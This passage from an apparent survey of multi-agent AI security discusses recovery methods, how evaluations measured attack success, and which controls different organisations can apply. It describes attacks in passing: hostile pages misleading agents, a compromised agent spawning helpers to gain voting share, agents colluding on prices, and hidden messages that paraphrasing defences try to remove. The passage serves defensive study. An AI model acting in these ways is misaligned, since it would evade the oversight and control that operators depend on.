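Several methods address parts of this process. Reid and colleagues recommend shutdown commands that pass from an agent to all its helpers, time limits after which helpers stop automatically, and checkpoints for returning agents to a known good state. Cai and colleagues propose a central registry that checks each agent's capabilities, memory restricted to what a role needs, and a way of tracking revisions so that agents don't keep working from old copies. Yang and colleagues list "self-healing" memory among the defences they surveyed. DynaTrust's replacement agents start with an empty memory, but this doesn't clean a notebook that other agents can read.

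Nobody has shown that these methods together restore a compromised team. Yang and colleagues found that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention and containment. The methods also can't undo some consequences. Once the firm has paid the wrong account, only the bank or the recipient can return the money.

### What the evaluations measured

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution was evaluating the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 42 tested an attack or failure, and 16 of the 42 also tested a defence. The audit doesn't cover every paper that proposes a defence, but its findings affect how to read the figures for all four layers.

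Thirteen of the works calculated an attack success rate, and they did not all count the same thing. Suppose the purchasing team runs 100 times with a hostile page present. In 40 runs the page misleads somebody, on average two of the six agents, and in 5 runs the coder changes the bank details. Three researchers could describe these runs as follows:

- 13% of agents misled (80 of 600)
- 40% of runs with at least one agent misled
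- 5% of runs ending in the harmful action

All three could call their figure the attack success rate, so Yang and colleagues ask researchers to name the unit and state which event counts as a success.

The four layers can't be ranked for the same reason. Wang and colleagues counted agents, Paul and Nandy counted attempts, and Chen and colleagues counted interactions. The main results on paraphrasing are measured in bits of hidden information or numbers of working games, so they can't be compared with these. Comparisons within a study are more reliable. G-Safeguard and SAIGuard, for example, were tested against the same attacks in the same teams.

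Team membership was fixed in 42 of the 44 works. The other two let agents start new ones to a limited extent, under a single administrator. Fixed membership matters most when testing pruning and credibility scoring, because both depend on how many agents are honest. If the one compromised agent in a team of five starts three helpers that also vote, the attacker's share of the membership rises from 20% to 50%. Testing a defence on the fixed team of five does not show how it would handle this change. The same limitation applies to tests of a fixed topology if new agents bring new links, and to tests of access lists written before those agents existed.

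The audit also looked for evidence that interaction between agents caused the failures. Twenty-one works studied failures that a single agent could also suffer, but only six ran a single agent for comparison. The other 15 can show that an attack worked on a team, but not that the team made it worse or that changing how the agents interact is the right remedy.

Some studies of topology partly avoid this weakness. In NetSafe and the G-Safeguard tests, agents answered alone before they read each other's messages, so errors that spread between agents can be separated from errors they make anyway. Roger and Greenblatt's bound for paraphrasing was measured on a single model, and nobody has shown that it holds for two agents that have worked together for weeks. The tests of FIDES also used single agents, so they could not reveal failures like the one that arose when CaMeL agents delegated work.

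Few of the tests would help an operator trace the remains of an attack, because that requires knowing how the recorded events depended on each other. Twenty works recorded everything the agents did, but Yang and colleagues found only one that reported these dependencies.

### Who can apply the controls

The tests mostly assume that one organisation runs every agent. Reid and colleagues, writing for the Gradient Institute in August 2026, distinguish this from two other settings. In one, several organisations share a set of rules, as on an online marketplace, and in the other, agents meet in an open environment where no authority governs them all. The table applies this distinction to the four layers and to recovery, with some entries inferred from the controls Reid and colleagues describe.

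| Control | One organisation | Shared rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology control | Set or cut any link | Manage its own agents' links; the platform can restrict traffic or suspend an agent | Choose which outside agents its own agents may contact |
| Credibility scoring | Score every agent | Use a shared reputation system with lasting identities | Consult public reputations, which other agents may have inflated |
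| Paraphrasing and formats | Rewrite any message or require a fixed format | Rewrite messages at its own boundary; the platform can enforce a common format | Rewrite incoming text and treat it as untrusted |
| Visibility limits | Control all data and memory, and hide votes | Filter what leaves, then rely on the agreement | Send as little as possible |
| Recovery | Shut down any agent and restore any state | Repair its own agents; use waiting periods and agreed incident plans | Repair its own agents and limit its losses in advance |

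An organisation can start dealing with an outside agent without noticing. If a supplier begins answering the purchasing team's emails through its own sales agent, the firm can't inspect that agent, score it from the inside or shut it down. Reid and colleagues warn that operators may misclassify systems like this when they expect a human on the other side.

Shared rules restore some of the lost control, but only if they bind everybody. For example, organisations benefit when their agents collude to keep prices high, so they have little reason to look for collusion. Reid and colleagues therefore want the agreement to make monitoring compulsory and the marketplace to watch for coordinated prices across all sellers. Even with a common message format, two firms can mean different things by a field called "deadline".

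Once data or a commitment reaches another organisation, the sender can't take it back alone. A waiting period before a transaction becomes final is therefore especially useful. In the earlier example, it gives the buyer a chance to notice that the deal exceeds the new limit.

In open environments, Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any outside agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems. An organisation can limit what its agent can do, or adopt voluntary standards for identity and reputation, which are still immature. Reputation is the weakest of the four layers in these environments because nobody is responsible for the accuracy of the scores.

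Hard limits still work in all three settings if software outside the agent enforces them. An agent that can place at most two orders a day, each for no more than £5,000, can't spend more than £10,000 a day on bad orders, however persuasive the agent on the other side is.
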